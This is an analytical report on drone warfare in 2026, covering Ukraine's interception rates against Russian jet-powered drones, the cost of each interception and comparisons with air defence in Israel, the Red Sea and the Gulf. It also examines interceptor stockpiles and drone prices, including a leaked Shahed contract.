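The table assumes 20 kilometers of warning, 90 seconds to launch and an interceptor that flies at 300 kilometers an hour.

| Attacking drone | Speed | Warning time | Time left after launch | Crew's reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller-driven Shahed | 180 km/h | 400 s | 310 s | 26 km |
| Jet-powered drone | 500 km/h | 144 s | 54 s | 4.5 km |
| Faster jet-powered drone | 800 km/h | 90 s | 0 s | 0 km |

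One crew could guard a strip 52 kilometers wide against propeller-driven Shaheds, if the interceptor's battery lasted long enough, but only 9 kilometers wide against jets. Ukraine would therefore need nearly six times as many crews to guard the same border against jets. The scenario in the last row is close to becoming real, as Russia is developing jet drones that fly at 800 kilometers an hour, according to *Russia is building jet drones that fly 800 kilometers per hour* (Mukhina, 2026).

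The interceptor also gets only one chance at a jet drone, because at 300 kilometers an hour it can't catch up once the drone has passed. If each pass has a 50 percent chance of success, an interceptor that gets three passes at a Shahed would bring it down 87.5 percent of the time. Jet drones also fly higher, so the interceptor uses up some of its few seconds climbing. In the fall, speed caps on Ukraine's Starshield connection made the chase even harder.

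Manufacturers are building jet engines for interceptors and training AI to guide the pursuit, according to *Jet-powered drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (Kullab and Yurchuk, 2026). In the example, doubling the interceptor's speed doubles the crew's reach against a 500-kilometer-an-hour drone, from 4.5 to 9 kilometers. Doubling the warning distance to 40 kilometers extends the old interceptor's reach even further, to 16.5 kilometers, because the 90 seconds lost at launch take up a smaller part of the warning time. Buying faster interceptors without more radars would therefore waste much of their speed.

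### What stops the jets

No single weapon stops jet drones reliably, so Ukraine combines aircraft, gun turrets and interceptors, Mukhina reports. Fighters matter most, and Mykhailo Drapatyi, now Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said that F-16s bring down 40 percent of the jet drones Ukraine destroys (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). An F-16 is faster than any of these drones, can chase one across several regions and carries its own radar. Guns work if the drone flies low and close by, but the gunner has very little time to aim. Ground-launched missiles are fast enough, but Ukraine is running low on them and needs the best ones for ballistic missiles, which interceptor drones can't stop.

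The defense has improved since September, though the monthly figures come from different sources:

| Month in 2026 | Jet drones launched | Share stopped | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | about 350 | not published | |
| July | about 1,500 | not published | |
| September | 2,730 | about 55% | about 1,230 |
| October | about 4,070 | 66% | about 1,390 |
| November, overnight raids | 2,809 | 73% | 747 |

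President Zelensky gave the September figures. The number of October launches is calculated from the official rate and the 2,688 jets stopped. The November numbers come from *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), a blog that adds up the Ukrainian air force's daily reports.

From September to October, Ukraine's interception rate against jet-powered drones rose by 11 percentage points, but more got through because Russia launched about 50% more of them. The apparent fall in launches in November is less certain, because the blog Owl Insight covers overnight raids and Russia also attacks by day. *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (Rushton, 2026) reports that on August 20, after a night bombardment killed 15 people, drones kept arriving over Kyiv in daylight and killed two more. The blog's October total of 5,984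 drones is lower than the 6,473 Shaheds the armed forces reported for that month, even though the blog includes decoys. Its November missile count is wrong, since it lists 194 shot down out of 159 launched, but its interception rates for drones agree fairly well with the official weekly ones.

No count is close to the 6,500 jet drones a month that Ukraine's prime minister warned of in November. Even at the pace of that month's last full week, Russia would launch about 4,800 a month.

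Interception rates also vary widely by drone type and by day. *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia’s Geran-4 jet drones, General Staff says* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that in late October Ukraine was stopping nearly 60 percent of Geran-4s, one of the newer jet models, but 80 percent in some attacks. NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026) reports that Ukraine stopped 146 jet drones, or 84 percent, in a single daytime raid on September 30. If each of the roughly 174 jet drones in that raid had independently had September's average 55 percent chance of being stopped, the rate would almost always have fallen between 48 and 62 percent. Something common to the whole raid must have helped the defenders. Possible explanations include the drones' route and daylight, which lets gunners and interceptor pilots see their targets. A planner who assumed that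 every raid would go like September 30 would badly underestimate the damage.

### One week in late November

Ukraine's General Staff reported that from November 22 to 28 its forces stopped 77.4 percent of jet drones and 91 percent of the rest. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia’s jet Shaheds in a week*, calculated that 255 jets and roughly 70 other drones were not stopped. Those figures are enough to work out how many Russia launched, because

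launches = drones not stopped ÷ (1 − interception rate)

For jets, that is 255 ÷ 0.226, or about 1,130. For the others, it is 70 ÷ 0.09, or about 780. The estimates are close to the General Staff's own figures of 1,126 jets and an average of 273 drones of all types a day, from the full statement published by the Ukrainian outlet Center for Investigative Journalism (2026).

| Type | Launched | Stopped | Not stopped | Interception rate |
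|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet-powered | 1,126 | 871 | 255 | 77% |
| Propeller-driven and decoys | about 785 | about 715 | about 70 | 91% |
| All | about 1,911 | about 1,586 | about 325 | 83% |

Jet-powered drones made up 59 percent of the launches but 78 percent of the drones that got through. Their share of the damage was probably even higher, because some of the 70 others must have been decoys. Some drones that get through crash or miss their targets, but Ukraine doesn't publish hits by type.

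The overall rate of 83 percent looks like a setback compared with mid-October. In one week that month, Ukraine stopped 2,282 of 2,597 drones, or 88 percent, by the General Staff's count in Vakarenko (2026). In the week after the one in the table, Russia launched over 1,750 drones and Ukraine stopped over 1,440, or 82 percent, according to Ukrinform (2026). The number that got through hardly changed:

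| Week | Launched | Interception rate | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-October | 2,597 | 88% | 315 |
| November 22–28 | about 1,911 | 83% | about 325 |
| November 28–December 4 | about 1,750 | 82% | about 310 |

The danger to power stations and apartment blocks was nearly the same in all three weeks. A government that reported only the interception rate would seem to have lost ground. If it reported only the number of drones shot down, it would seem to have done best in the October week, but only because Russia launched more drones then.

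The overall interception rate also depends on the mix of drones. At late November's two rates, about 170 of a week's 1,911 drones would have got through if none were jets, and about 430 if all were. Russia can therefore lower the overall rate by launching a larger share of jets, even if Ukraine gets no worse at stopping either type. It has been doing so, and in the week to December 4 jets made up more than two-thirds of launches. On one night that week, jets were 52 of 77 drones, and for the third night in a row Ukraine stopped a smaller share of jets than of other drones, according to *Jet drones made up 52 of 77 in Russia's overnight wave* (Vivdych, 2026).

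Drapatyi gave somewhat better rates on December 6, saying Ukraine could stop at least 80 percent of jet-powered drones and, depending on the weather, 95 to 100 percent of ordinary Shaheds. The General Staff's numbers for the week to December 4 come to roughly 77 percent for jet-powered drones, so 80 percent is slightly high as an average. Drapatyi still called the remaining 20 percent "a bloody awful situation." The United Nations reported that 95 percent more civilians were killed in Ukraine in October 2026 than a year earlier. Ballistic missiles and other weapons caused some of those deaths, so the rise doesn't measure the effect of drones alone.

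### What each interception costs

UNITED24 Media compares a $100,000 Shahed with a $5 million PAC-3, the missile that the American Patriot system fires. The other two prices below are round figures for each type of weapon.

| Weapon | Rough price of one shot | Shaheds Russia could buy for that |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor drone | $3,000 | 0.03 |
| Short-range air-to-air missile | $500,000 | 5 |
| Patriot PAC-3 missile | $5 million | 50 |

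An interceptor drone that succeeded one time in ten would still cost $30,000 per Shahed destroyed, less than a third of the Shahed's price. Either missile costs more than the Shahed even if it never misses. Machine-gun ammunition is cheaper than any of these weapons, and jamming costs almost nothing per drone, but the crews, trucks and transmitters have to be in the right place. Even when the target is worth a missile, Ukraine can't replace missiles fast enough to use one on every drone.

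Jet drones have made this worse by getting past the cheapest weapons. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, argues that they threaten the cheap layer that keeps air defense affordable, though they don't defeat Ukraine's missile defenses. If F-16s brought down 40 percent of the 871 jet drones destroyed in the late November week, they destroyed about 350. At that rate, using one missile per drone would cost $175 million a week and use up about 18,000 missiles a year, far more than American factories make. The pilots must therefore be bringing down many of the drones with cannon or cheaper guided rockets. Drapatyi confirmed that Ukraine has trouble getting enough air-to-air missiles for its F-16s and MiGs.

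If the F-16s had been grounded that week and nothing had taken their place, Ukraine would have stopped only 46 percent of the jet-powered drones, and about 600 would have got through instead of 255. Other weapons would probably have caught some of those, but the estimate shows how much Ukraine's interception rate depends on a few dozen expensive aircraft. Fighters are still useful in this war, but their new job of shooting down cheap drones wears out airframes and uses up missiles.

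Russia also pays more for faster drones, because a jet engine costs more than a propeller engine. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans expect weapons derived from the Geran to become more like cruise missiles, because Russia needs both large numbers and a reasonable chance of getting through air defenses. They also think that in a war with NATO, Russia might put more effort into cruise and ballistic missiles than into ever larger numbers of drones, because it would need to knock out important military targets quickly.

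### Ukraine's strikes on Russia

Ukraine seems to launch even more drones at Russia than Russia launches at Ukraine. Russia's defense ministry said it destroyed 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November 2026, including 1,441 in one night, after 19,105 in October. In one October week it claimed to have destroyed 5,695 fixed-wing drones, Interfax (2026) reported. Neither the ministry nor Ukraine says how many drones Ukraine launched, so nobody can calculate an interception rate from these totals. Owl Insight considers the totals heavily manipulated, because people in Russia keep posting videos of drones hitting their targets.

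A better estimate comes from a RUSI study based on interviews with Ukrainian officers. When Ukraine sends 100 to 150 drones at a well-defended site, about 10 typically reach it, or 7 to 10 percent, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. This figure applies only to well-defended sites, though people often quote it as if it covered all Ukrainian strikes. Russia can't defend every refinery, depot and factory, and Ukraine has become good at finding the undefended ones. Ukraine also favors sites with fuel or other sensitive materials, where a few drones can start a large fire.

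The drones cost $20,000 to $80,000 each, so a raid on a well-defended site costs $2 million to $12 million, or $200,000 to $1.2 million for each drone that gets through. Ten small warheads alone would be a poor return, but the drones that fail also help to exhaust the air defenses. Ukraine often needs more than 100 drones to do this on a single line of approach, and it then sends cruise missiles or larger drones through the gap. More complicated attacks have occasionally outmaneuvered the defenses, but Ukraine has rarely managed to repeat them.

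Expensive precision weapons have lost effectiveness too. GMLRS is a satellite-guided rocket that the American HIMARS launcher fires at targets behind the front. Ukraine's armed forces told RUSI that nearly 70 percent of these rockets hit their targets in 2022, around 30 percent in 2023 and 2024, and often only about 8 percent in 2025. "Often" suggests that the last figure describes many attacks rather than the average for the year. At 8 percent, a hit takes about 12 rockets instead of fewer than two, so each hit costs almost nine times as much at the same price per rocket.

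Russia achieved this partly by shooting the rockets down and partly by jamming their satellite navigation, especially near the front, where jammers are concentrated. Ukraine also had trouble getting accurate coordinates for its targets. It may need up to ten ATACMS ballistic missiles to destroy one air defense radar, and Russia often intercepts more than half of the Storm Shadow cruise missiles and other high-value weapons Ukraine sends, even in combined attacks. RUSI's researchers think hit rates can rise again with better reconnaissance, jamming and combinations of weapons. Cheap drones and expensive rockets both become less effective as the other side learns to stop them, but an army has fewer expensive rockets to spare while it adapts.

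Shooting down drones uses up Russia's missiles faster than its factories replace them, particularly for the short-range Osa and Pantsir systems. In November 2025 Russian crews were fitting Osa launchers with outdated naval missiles, which required changes to the vehicle. Buk launchers often appear with only one or two missiles. Russia is saving missiles for its long-range S-400 systems and has greatly increased production of Pantsir missiles.

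## Massed drones against air defenses in other wars

Ukraine needed years to learn to shoot down cheap drones with cheap weapons. Most other countries that have faced large drone attacks had more money, plenty of jets and much less practice. They generally stopped a similar or larger share of the drones, but spent far more to stop each one. Armenia, which had little modern air defense in 2020, did much worse.

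### Israel, American bases and the Red Sea

Iran first attacked Israel directly on the night of April 13, 2024, with about 170 drones and many cruise and ballistic missiles. The Israeli military said no drone reached Israel. In June 2025 Iran launched more than 1,000 drones in twelve days, and by the military's count only one hit anything, a house in Beit She'an. Israel's censors can keep hits on bases out of the news, but a drone that exploded in a town would be hard to hide.

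Distance helped the defenders. A propeller-driven drone takes more than five hours to fly the 1,000 kilometers or so from Iran, and Israeli, American and other jets could hunt it for much of the way. One widely quoted estimate put Israel's bill for the April night at over $1 billion, but that includes defense against ballistic missiles. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* reports that the United States fired four to seven SM-3s that night, which are ship-launched interceptors for use against ballistic missiles. In June 2025 it fired about 80 more, plus over 150 interceptors from THAAD, a ground-based system also used against ballistic missiles.

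American soldiers in the Middle East had more trouble with much smaller attacks. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell 2025), a CNAS study of American drone defenses, describes a brigade that guarded eight bases against Iranian-backed militias. Between October 2023 and February 2024, the brigade shot down 93 of about 115 drones, or 81 percent. The militias usually sent one or two at a time, too few to saturate the defenses. But the drones flew low, sometimes along the corridors that American aircraft used for landing, and most radars could detect them only about six kilometers away, a distance a Shahed covers in two minutes.

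At Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan, a drone killed three soldiers after the crew saw it on radar and dismissed it as possibly birds or trash. Al-Asad air base in Iraq had flat surroundings and a radar with three times the range, and its defenders shot down 39 drones in a row. If each drone had an independent 81 percent chance of being stopped, the chance of stopping every drone in a given run of 39 would be about 1 in 4,000.

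In the Red Sea, American ships and aircraft shot down an estimated 480 Houthi drones between November 2023 and January 2025. The Houthis made 315 drone and missile attacks on ships up to December 2024, and about 57 of them (18 percent) caused damage, mostly to merchant ships. A count of hits also leaves out the cost to the many shipping companies that sent their vessels around Africa.

The US Navy spent over $1 billion on interceptors in this campaign. Ships fired about 240 air defense missiles, many of them at Houthi missiles, so jets, guns or other means must have downed at least half of the 480 drones. Dividing the total spending by 480 therefore gives a misleading figure of about $2 million per drone.

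### Karabakh in 2020 and India and Pakistan in 2025

Armenia's main problem in 2020 was that many of its air defenses couldn't reach the drones. Its short-range, Soviet-designed Osa and Strela-10 missiles couldn't climb as high as Azerbaijan's TB2s usually flew. Azerbaijan also sent old An-2 biplanes, converted to fly uncrewed, over Armenian positions. Air defense crews that fired at the biplanes revealed their own locations, which TB2s and Harops then attacked. By early November 2020 the blog Oryx, which counts wrecks in photographs and video, had found about 26 lost Armenian air defense missile systems and 25 lost Azerbaijani drones.

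Neither Azerbaijan nor Armenia published a reliable interception rate, so their war can't be compared directly with the others. It is also a poor example of massed cheap drones beating a modern defense, because Azerbaijan used fairly few TB2s and each cost millions of dollars. The TB2s were effective because they could watch and strike from a height that few Armenian weapons could reach.

India and Pakistan both had much better defenses when they fought for four days in May 2025. India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones toward 36 places on the night of May 8, apparently in part to test India's air defenses. Indian forces used jamming, missiles and old anti-aircraft guns against them. India sent Harop drones at Pakistani air defenses and said it had knocked out a radar system in Lahore. Pakistan said it had shot down 77 Indian drones by May 9.

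Neither government gave figures for launches and interceptions that the other accepted, and Pakistan at first denied attacking at all. Drones seem to have done limited damage on either side, and the more serious strikes on air bases seem to have come from missiles. The fighting suggests that countries with many anti-aircraft guns can handle a few hundred small drones for a few nights, but it was too short to show whether either side would have run out of weapons or ammunition.

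### Iran's attacks on the Gulf states

The largest test outside Ukraine began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran struck back at Israel, Jordan and, according to ORF Middle East, every member of the Gulf Cooperation Council. A ceasefire ended the first phase after 39 days, but fighting resumed in the summer. In November, Iran was again attacking Kuwait and Bahrain, according to *Iran attacks US bases in Gulf countries despite diplomatic efforts* (Alashray, 2026).

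These are the official drone counts for the first month. The UAE's comes from Janes and the others from TRT World.

| State | Drones | What the state counted |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 1,977 | Engaged |
| Saudi Arabia | 1,006 | Launched at the country |
| Kuwait | 616 | Intercepted |
| Bahrain | 391 | Shot down or otherwise stopped |
| Qatar | 93 | Drone attacks |
| Oman | 19 | Launched at the country |

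They total about 4,100. Jordan reported another 262 drones and missiles combined. Drones made up about 71 percent of Iran's recorded strikes in the first week, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf*, but Iran relied more on missiles against Qatar.

The UAE published the most useful figures, because it reported drones detected as well as drones stopped. By March 3 it had detected 812 and intercepted 755, according to Mills (2026). By March 9 the totals were 1,440 and 1,359, according to Kiprinform's *Gulf states report Iranian missile and drone attacks during US-Israeli air war* (2026). Subtracting one pair from the other gives the rate for each period:

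| Period | Detected per day | Interception rate | Fell on UAE territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 28–March 3 | 203 | 93% | 57 |
| March 4–9 | 105 | 96% | 24 |

The share that got through fell by nearly half when the attacks got smaller. This fits the saturation model, but the crews were also gaining experience, and the figures don't show how much each factor contributed. Other states' rates are less credible. On March 3, Kuwait reported intercepting all 384 drones it had detected, although a drone had hit its international airport. Qatar had stopped only 24 of 39.

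The UAE did slightly worse than Israel, probably in part because Dubai is only about 150 kilometers from the Iranian coast, a distance a Shahed can cover in under an hour.

The drones that got through did serious economic damage. In March a drone strike started a fire at the Ruwais industrial complex in Abu Dhabi, and the operator shut down a refinery with a capacity of 922,000 barrels a day. Crowded skies also led Kuwaiti air defenses to shoot down three American F-15Es by mistake. The military effect was smaller. Park's CSIS analysis, *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, found that Iran's drones and missiles had caused casualties and extensive damage to bases but had not reduced American and allied operations.

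Small attacks kept killing people long after the first wave. The Levant Files' *Iran's Low-Density War* (2026) reports that a drone hit Kuwait's airport terminal on June 3, killing one person and wounding 63, and that drones killed two Italian contractors in Kuwait in late November. Iran denied responsibility for both attacks.

### Is an expensive missile wasted on a cheap drone?

Fighter jets were the Gulf states' main weapon against drones, according to The Irish Times' *‘It’s not sustainable’* (2026). An F-16 costs more than $25,000 an hour to fly, and a Sidewinder air-to-air missile costs about $485,000. A Shahed costs $20,000 to $50,000. Critics conclude that the defender loses every time it shoots down a Shahed this way. Samuel Bendett said defenders must use cheaper resources.

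The 1,440 drones Iran used against the UAE in the first ten days cost about $50 million, at $35,000 each. The table shows what it would have cost to destroy 1,359 of them with a single type of weapon. The estimates are based on one flying hour for each drone that a jet shoots down and one shot per drone, except for interceptor drones, which are assumed to succeed 60 percent of the time.

| Weapon | Cost per drone destroyed | Total | Compared with Iran's cost |
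|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4 million | $5.4 billion | 108 times |
| Jet with a Sidewinder | $510,000 | $693 million | 14 times |
| Jet with a guided rocket | $50,000 | $68 million | 1.3 times |
| Interceptor drone | $3,500 | $5 million | a tenth |

The real cost was probably well below the Sidewinder figure, because pilots tried to use their cannon first and helicopters also shot down drones. Even so, Iran's drones very likely cost less than shooting them down did.

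Only 81 drones fell on the UAE, so Iran paid about $620,000 for each one that got through, and some of those hit nothing important. For the UAE, a $510,000 interception is worthwhile if it prevents more than that much damage on average. If closing the Ruwais refinery costs $10 for every barrel it doesn't process, one lost day costs $9 million, about as much as 18 interceptions. Jeremy Binnie of Janes similarly argues in *Sting, Hydra and Hellfire* (Harding, 2026) that the defender should compare the missile's price with the cost of losing what it protects.

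Even $693 million is only about half a day of the UAE's economic output, but a year at that pace would cost about $25 billion, or around 5 percent of output. A defense that relies on expensive interceptors is therefore much better suited to a ten-day campaign than to a war as long as Ukraine's.

Tom Karako of CSIS prefers to ask what a country can afford and how soon it can stop the launches. Some evidence suggests that bombing can reduce launches quickly. Iran's drone launches fell by 83 percent after a week of war, though Iran may also have been saving drones. In the Red Sea, Houthi drone strikes fell by 55 percent within a month after the United States stepped up its bombing in March 2025. But neither campaign ended the threat permanently, and few countries can bomb an attacker's launch sites as heavily as the United States can.

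### Interceptor stocks

Rich countries can afford expensive interceptors, but they can use them faster than manufacturers can replace them. The United States had about 2,330 Patriot interceptors before the Iran war and used 1,060 to 1,430 of them in the first 39 days, according to CSIS estimates in Small Wars Journal (2026). Korte (2026) reports that 759 to 827 were left by late July. American forces received 172 new ones in fiscal year 2026, according to Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026). At that rate, replacing the roughly 1,500 used by August would take almost nine years.

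Production is growing slowly. Factories make about 650 Patriot interceptors a year, and half go to other countries. The Army has asked for 3,203 in its 2027 budget, but deliveries won't start until May 2029. Park argues in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* that the problem is now time rather than money. The shortage also affects other wars. In August an American official called interceptor stocks in Europe "beyond critical" (Arab News, *US Patriot missile stocks in Europe are 'beyond critical'*, 2026).

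Cheap drones probably caused only a small part of this shortage. Quwa's *US Pursues Low-Cost Interceptors and Lasers Against Shahed Swarms* cites American officials who said the military had relied on Patriots against Shaheds. But CSIS says the United States did so only rarely, although Gulf states may have done it early on. Fabian Hoffmann of the University of Oslo estimated that missile-defense systems stopped 5 to 10 percent of the drones.

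*$6m fireworks* uses his estimate to calculate how many interceptors the Gulf states and American forces there had by then fired to stop at least 887 missiles and 2,581 drones. At two interceptors per missile and one for every 20 drones, the total is about 1,900, including about 130 for drones. At three per missile and one for every ten drones, it is about 2,900, including 260 for drones. In both cases, less than a tenth of the interceptors were used on drones.

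The stockpile argument is therefore much stronger for ballistic missiles, which have no cheap counter. Against drones, the scarcer resources may be air-to-air missiles, pilots and working aircraft. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, warned that flying jets around the clock would cause more breakdowns and require more maintenance.

### Guns, imported interceptors and lasers

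Before 2026, navies and air forces were looking for cheaper ways to shoot down drones. Sailors on the destroyer USS Mason tried its 5-inch gun against Houthi drones. A destroyer carries 600 shells for the gun, while its missile tubes are hard to reload at sea. American F-16s began using laser-guided rockets that cost less than $40,000 each. Attack helicopters did well against drones in the UAE, but Gulf states have fewer helicopters than jets, and each covers a smaller area.

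Ground-based guns are cheap to fire but protect only a small area. The American C-RAM gun fires up to 75 rounds a second at $80 a round, so a two-second burst costs up to $12,000. The risk of its own shells falling back down limits its use over cities. According to War on the Rocks, the old German Gepard gun costs a few thousand dollars per engagement and has a very good reputation in Ukraine. The Gulf, however, had few anti-aircraft guns of any kind.

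The biggest change after the war began was the import of Ukrainian methods. By late March the United States said it had sent 10,000 Ukrainian-developed interceptor drones to the Middle East, and Ukraine had sent a team of advisers. One Ukrainian model, the Sting, costs $2,100. UNITED24 Media reports that Volodymyr Zelensky also suggested exchanging interceptor drones for the Gulf states' Patriot missiles, which would give each side the weapon it was short of.

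There seems to be no public count of the Iranian drones that the imported interceptors have destroyed. The success rate of over 60 percent comes from Ukrainian officials, and crews in the Gulf may do worse until they have comparable sensors and training.

Lasers have a mixed combat record. In May 2025 Israel's defense ministry said its air force had shot down scores of aerial threats with prototype lasers during the war that began in 2023. Israel also used a laser against Iranian drones in 2026, and its makers promise that each shot costs almost nothing. The U.S. Army had less success with the four 50-kilowatt lasers it sent to the Middle East in 2024, which soldiers found cumbersome and ineffective. By September 2025 the Pentagon had spent $3.3 billion on lasers and microwave weapons over ten years without bringing any into full operation.

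A large enough group of drones can saturate even a working laser, because it attacks one drone at a time. A Shahed covers 5 kilometers in 100 seconds. If a laser has that range and needs seven seconds to burn through a drone and aim at the next, it could stop about 14 Shaheds arriving together, and fewer in haze or dust. High-power microwaves can disable several drones at once, but only at very short range.

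Pettyjohn and Campbell argue that the Pentagon spent money on the wrong mix of weapons. Its spending on systems that could counter drones rose 54 percent, from $4.8 billion in 2015 to a planned $7.4 billion in 2025, though they describe the increase as more than double. Much of the money went to costly missile defenses such as Patriot. The Coyote interceptor, at about $126,500 each, was the most reliable weapon at the American bases, yet the Army bought only 172 in 2022 and 203 in 2023.

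The Army's later plans were also modest by the standards of 2026. It planned nine counter-drone batteries, with 15 to 20 launchers per battery and four Coyotes per launcher. Together they would have 540 to 720 interceptors ready to fire, fewer than the 812 drones the UAE detected in four days. The 10,000 interceptors sent to the Middle East are far more numerous, but they have a shorter range than many of the weapons they supplement.

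### Defense against coordinated attacks

None of these defenders is known to have faced a swarm. A US admiral described some Houthi drones as roaming assigned areas in search of ships, which requires some autonomy but no cooperation between drones. High interception rates against uncoordinated drones don't show how a defense would do against a swarm.

Pettyjohn and Campbell explored this with a tabletop exercise set 42 days into a war over Taiwan. Three teams planned American defenses against Chinese attacks that the researchers had scripted. One attack used a swarm of about 220 small drones that could reorganize after losses, and another used 30 autonomous jet drones. The researchers concluded that American forces would probably struggle against large swarms without microwave weapons and AI to help assign targets. They assumed that the swarms would work as designed, so their conclusion is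 an informed judgment rather than a test result.

The exercise gives better evidence about distance. On Yonaguni, a Japanese island of less than 11 square miles, the Marines' defenses could protect one another and were ample against the two simpler attacks. On Mindanao, in the Philippines, the air bases were about 100 miles apart. Short-range weapons at one base couldn't defend another, and there weren't enough to cover every base.

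## Whether drones are getting more expensive

Most of the cost comparisons so far have given each type of drone a single price, but both armies keep changing what they buy. The price of a fixed model may be quite different from the price of a drone that still works against the enemy's latest defenses. The cost of the whole system also includes the crew, scout drones, relays and radars, and the cost per hit also depends on how often the drone succeeds. One of these measures can rise while another falls.

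Suppose a basic FPV drone costs $600 and hits 30 percent of the time. A year later mass production has cut its price to $500, but new jammers have cut its hit rate to 10 percent. An improved version costs $1,000 and gets the hit rate back to 30 percent.

| Drone | Price | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, first year | $600 | 30% | $2,000 |
| Basic, second year | $500 | 10% | $5,000 |
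| Improved, second year | $1,000 | 30% | $3,333 |

The price of the basic drone has fallen 17 percent, but each hit with it costs two and a half times as much as before the jammers arrived. The improved drone costs twice as much as the basic one but hits three times as often, so it costs less per hit. Each hit with it still costs two-thirds more than a hit with the basic drone did before the jamming.

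Crews and equipment strengthen the case for the better drone. If p is the drone's price, s the other costs of one flight and h the hit rate, then

cost per hit = (p + s) / h

With $500 of other costs per flight, a hit costs $10,000 with the basic drone and $5,000 with the improved one. Including these costs increases the improved drone's saving per hit from a third to a half.

*Mass Precision Strike*, a RUSI study of drone design (Bronk and Watling, 2024), counts launch crews, command links, planning tools, intelligence support and design teams as parts of the weapon. It also says the weapon's software, sensors and radios need updates every 6 to 12 weeks. Training one operator takes three to four weeks, according to RUSI. If a crew costs $10,000 a month and makes three confirmed hits in that time, which Brovdi gave as the Ukrainian average, each hit costs $3,333 in crew expenses alone. At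 the ten hits he wants, that falls to $1,000, which saves more than any discount on a $500 drone could.

### Prices since 2022

The word "drone" covers too many kinds of weapons for an average price to mean much. European Security & Defence points out that a "kamikaze drone" can be a $200 quadcopter with a grenade warhead or an Israeli Harop, which costs almost as much as many cruise missiles. The table therefore lists each type separately.

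| Date | Weapon | Price | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Pegasus FPV drone | under $500 | Maker |
| Early 2024 | FPV drone with antitank grenade | $800–1,800 | Researchers' estimate |
| Early 2024 | More reliable FPV drone | about $3,000 | Researchers' estimate |
| 2024–25 | FPV drone, one flight | about $500 | Jajcay |
| July 2026 | FPV drone | $400 | Press report |
| November 2026 | Fiber alone for a 30-kilometer FPV drone | almost $1,000 | Maker |
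| 2022 | Shahed, in an order of 6,000 | $193,000 | Leaked negotiations |
| 2023 | Shahed made in Russia, production cost | $48,800 | Leaked plan |
| July 2026 | Ukrainian FP-1 one-way attack drone | $55,000–75,000 | Maker |
| Early 2026 | Sting interceptor drone | $2,100–2,500 | Press reports |

A basic FPV drone probably costs no more than it did in 2023. Bronk and Watling's higher figures for early 2024 include a grenade, which alone can cost $100 to $500. The $400 price comes from Chiu (2026), *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone*, and Chiu has reason to choose a low figure because the article contrasts the drone's price with the helicopter's. Interceptor drones are too new to show a trend, though the jet engines that makers are now adding will raise their price.

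Contracts would be better evidence of prices than press reports, but Ukraine's announcements tend to give volumes without unit prices. The Ukrainian news site h.ua reported that by October 2026 the country's Defense Procurement Agency had contracted for four times as many drones as in all of 2025. FPV contracts were up 54 percent and FPV deliveries had risen almost 3.7-fold. The gap between those two increases isn't evidence of a change in price, because factories may deliver in one year what the agency ordered in another.

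In July 2026 Ukrainian investigators were examining an alleged scheme to inflate the prices of drones that the agency bought. Regionews (2026) put the scheme at 7 billion hryvnias (about $156 million). If the allegation is true, some contract prices overstate what the drones cost to make.

### What the leaked Shahed contract shows

The most detailed prices for any attack drone come from hackers who broke into the mail servers of Sahara Thunder, an Iranian front company. According to Militarnyi's *The cost of Shahed-136 for Russia has been reported*, Iran first asked Russia for 23 million rubles ($375,000) per drone. The two sides settled on 18 million rubles ($290,000) per drone for an order of 2,000, or 12 million ($193,000) per drone for an order of 6,000.

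The total price for 6,000 drones, including technology, equipment and software, was $1.75 billion, or about $292,000 per drone. *Alabuga's Shahed 136 Warheads* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2024) gives the same total. C4ADS (2025), an American research organization that investigates illicit networks, concluded that battlefield evidence bears out the collaboration described in the leaked documents. This evidence supports the documents in general but can't confirm each price in them.

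The discount gives some idea of what volume can do. If it came entirely from spreading a fixed cost F over N drones, each with its own cost v, the price would be

v + F / N

On that assumption, the two offers imply a fixed cost of about $290 million plus about $145,000 per drone, so no order, however large, would have brought the price per drone below about $145,000.

Local production was expected to save much more. In its plan for 2023, the Russian factory projected a production cost of 4.4 million rubles ($48,800) per drone once it made nearly all the parts itself. That is 75 percent below Iran's price for the large order in dollars but 63 percent below it in rubles, because the ruble had fallen in the meantime. But the factory planned to charge its customer 14.9 million rubles ($165,500), which was more than Iran's price in rubles. According to Militarnyi, the markup probably paid for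 production lines and other investment.

The same Shahed could therefore be priced at $49,000 or $165,000 in the same year. The commonly cited range of $20,000 to $50,000 looks like a production cost, and Russia's army may have paid much more. These figures are all planned or negotiated prices, so they don't establish what a Shahed costs in 2026.

No equally good figure exists for the jet-powered versions, but the prices of Russian cruise missiles give a rough upper limit. Militarnyi's *From Kalibr to Kinzhal* gives contract prices of 146 million rubles ($1.4–1.8 million) for the R-500 missile and about $2 million for the Kalibr.

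A jet-powered drone is also worth more to Russia because it is more likely to reach its target. In the last full week of November, about 23 of every 100 jets got through Ukraine's defenses, compared with 9 of every 100 other drones. At those rates, a jet is the cheaper way to get a warhead through if it costs less than about two and a half times as much as a propeller-driven Shahed. If a propeller-driven Shahed costs $48,800, Russia could pay up to about $120,000 for a jet. This estimate is rough because the figure for other drones includes decoys.

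### The fiber shortage of 2026

Fiber-optic drones have become more expensive. Clover and Langley (2026) reported in the Financial Times that the price of high-quality fiber rose from about $4 to almost $30 per kilometer in the spring, citing traders and Ukrainian drone makers. The Russian state-owned site InoSMI republished the article in abridged translation.

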